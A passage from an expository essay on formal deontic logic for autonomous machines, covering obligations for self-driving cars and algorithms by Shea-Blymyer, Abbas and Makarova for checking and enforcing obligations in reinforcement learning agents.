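If a collision has become unavoidable, the first obligation no longer holds, while the second holds trivially because the car isn't seeing to the collision. Over a long drive, hardly any present action guarantees that there will be no collision, so a car would keep failing to meet the first obligation. The second is easier to meet because it permits any optimal action that leaves a safe future open, but a car can meet it while taking a serious risk.

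Another rule is that right of way is "given, not taken". Let r be "car a drives on" and g be "the others have given way to a". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first try an obligation to see to it that ¬r ∨ g. If the car is sliding on a wet road and can't stop, r is settled, and the obligation becomes one to see to it that the others give way. They reject this as unreasonable because the car doesn't control other drivers. To guarantee g, the car would have to take away their option of not giving way, just as an agent who must guarantee a result has reason to lock a door rather than ask.

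Their replacement is that a should always see to it that if the others haven't given way, a does not drive on. But "if not g, then not r" is logically equivalent to "¬r ∨ g", and stit operators treat equivalent sentences alike, so the sliding car has the same problem. The conduct version of the rule about rear-end collisions suggests a better solution:

O[a cstit: ¬[a dstit: r ∧ ¬g]]

A sliding car satisfies this trivially, because it does not see to it that it drives on.

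Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also criticise the proposal because it makes a car responsible only for its own collisions. A car that brakes repeatedly may lead the driver behind to brake too, so that a third car runs into the second. They represent this as the first car seeing to it that the other two have an accident, and conclude that the proposal allows cars to facilitate accidents. The conclusion is plausible, but the formula covers only cases in which the other drivers can no longer avoid the accident. If they still can, the first car has only made the accident more likely, and stit needs probabilities to represent that.

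### Machines that learn their policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards which action to take in each state. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rank a machine's actions by expected value and ask what its best policy ensures if the machine follows it indefinitely. Their algorithm finds that policy, removes all actions outside it from the model, and checks whether the required formula holds.

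They tested it on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions. For the seven formulas they list, checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor. Checking whether the machine had *some* policy that ensured the result took 47 to 63 seconds. The algorithm assumes a single best policy and breaks ties if there are several. Their definition requires every best policy to ensure the result, so after a tie the algorithm could report an obligation the machine doesn't have.

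A second algorithm changes a policy to meet a requirement. In a small simulated city, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in high wind, and each move goes as planned with a probability of 0.7. The shortest route passes a playground, which the drone should avoid with a probability of at least 0.75. The highest expected reward for any policy was 142. The most successful of three methods raised the probability of avoiding the playground to about 0.75 with an expected reward of nearly 120, roughly 15 per cent lower. However, the probability fluctuated around the threshold and sometimes fell below it.

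This requirement has the same form as the archer's guarantee of a high chance of a hit. A drone that follows the policy meets the requirement even if the wind blows it over the playground. This may be acceptable for a safety rule, since nobody can remove the risk entirely. The requirement is also separate from the drone's rewards, which the second algorithm doesn't change. By the logic's definition, the drone still has no *obligation* to avoid the playground, because its highest-scoring policy does not avoid it.

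On this approach, a machine ought to do whatever its best policy ensures, and which policy is best depends on the machine's rewards. An order to the machine therefore creates an obligation only if it changes those rewards. By contrast, a manager's order to a person creates an obligation whether or not the person would gain by carrying it out.

Makarova and Abbas separate the two by supposing that a second, unstated set of rewards lies behind the obligation. Their algorithm begins with a policy that meets the requirement. At each state it considers only actions that keep the chance of meeting the requirement high enough, and it switches if one of them increases the machine's reward. They prove that this ends in a policy that no single permitted switch can improve, though a better policy may exist. In one test, a robot in a six-state grid had to reach a goal without first entering a hazard.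 Even with some random switching to help it escape such policies, the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. All reported running times were below 0.2 seconds, but the examples were tiny.

Makarova and Abbas count all other agents as part of the machine's uncertain environment. This is harmless for a robot in a grid, but if an assistant hires b, the model would treat b's decision as chance. It could give the probability that the report arrives, but not the probability that b sees to it that the report arrives. Herzig and colleagues' logic of control and attempts represents the assistant and b as separate agents, but it has no probabilities for whether b refuses.
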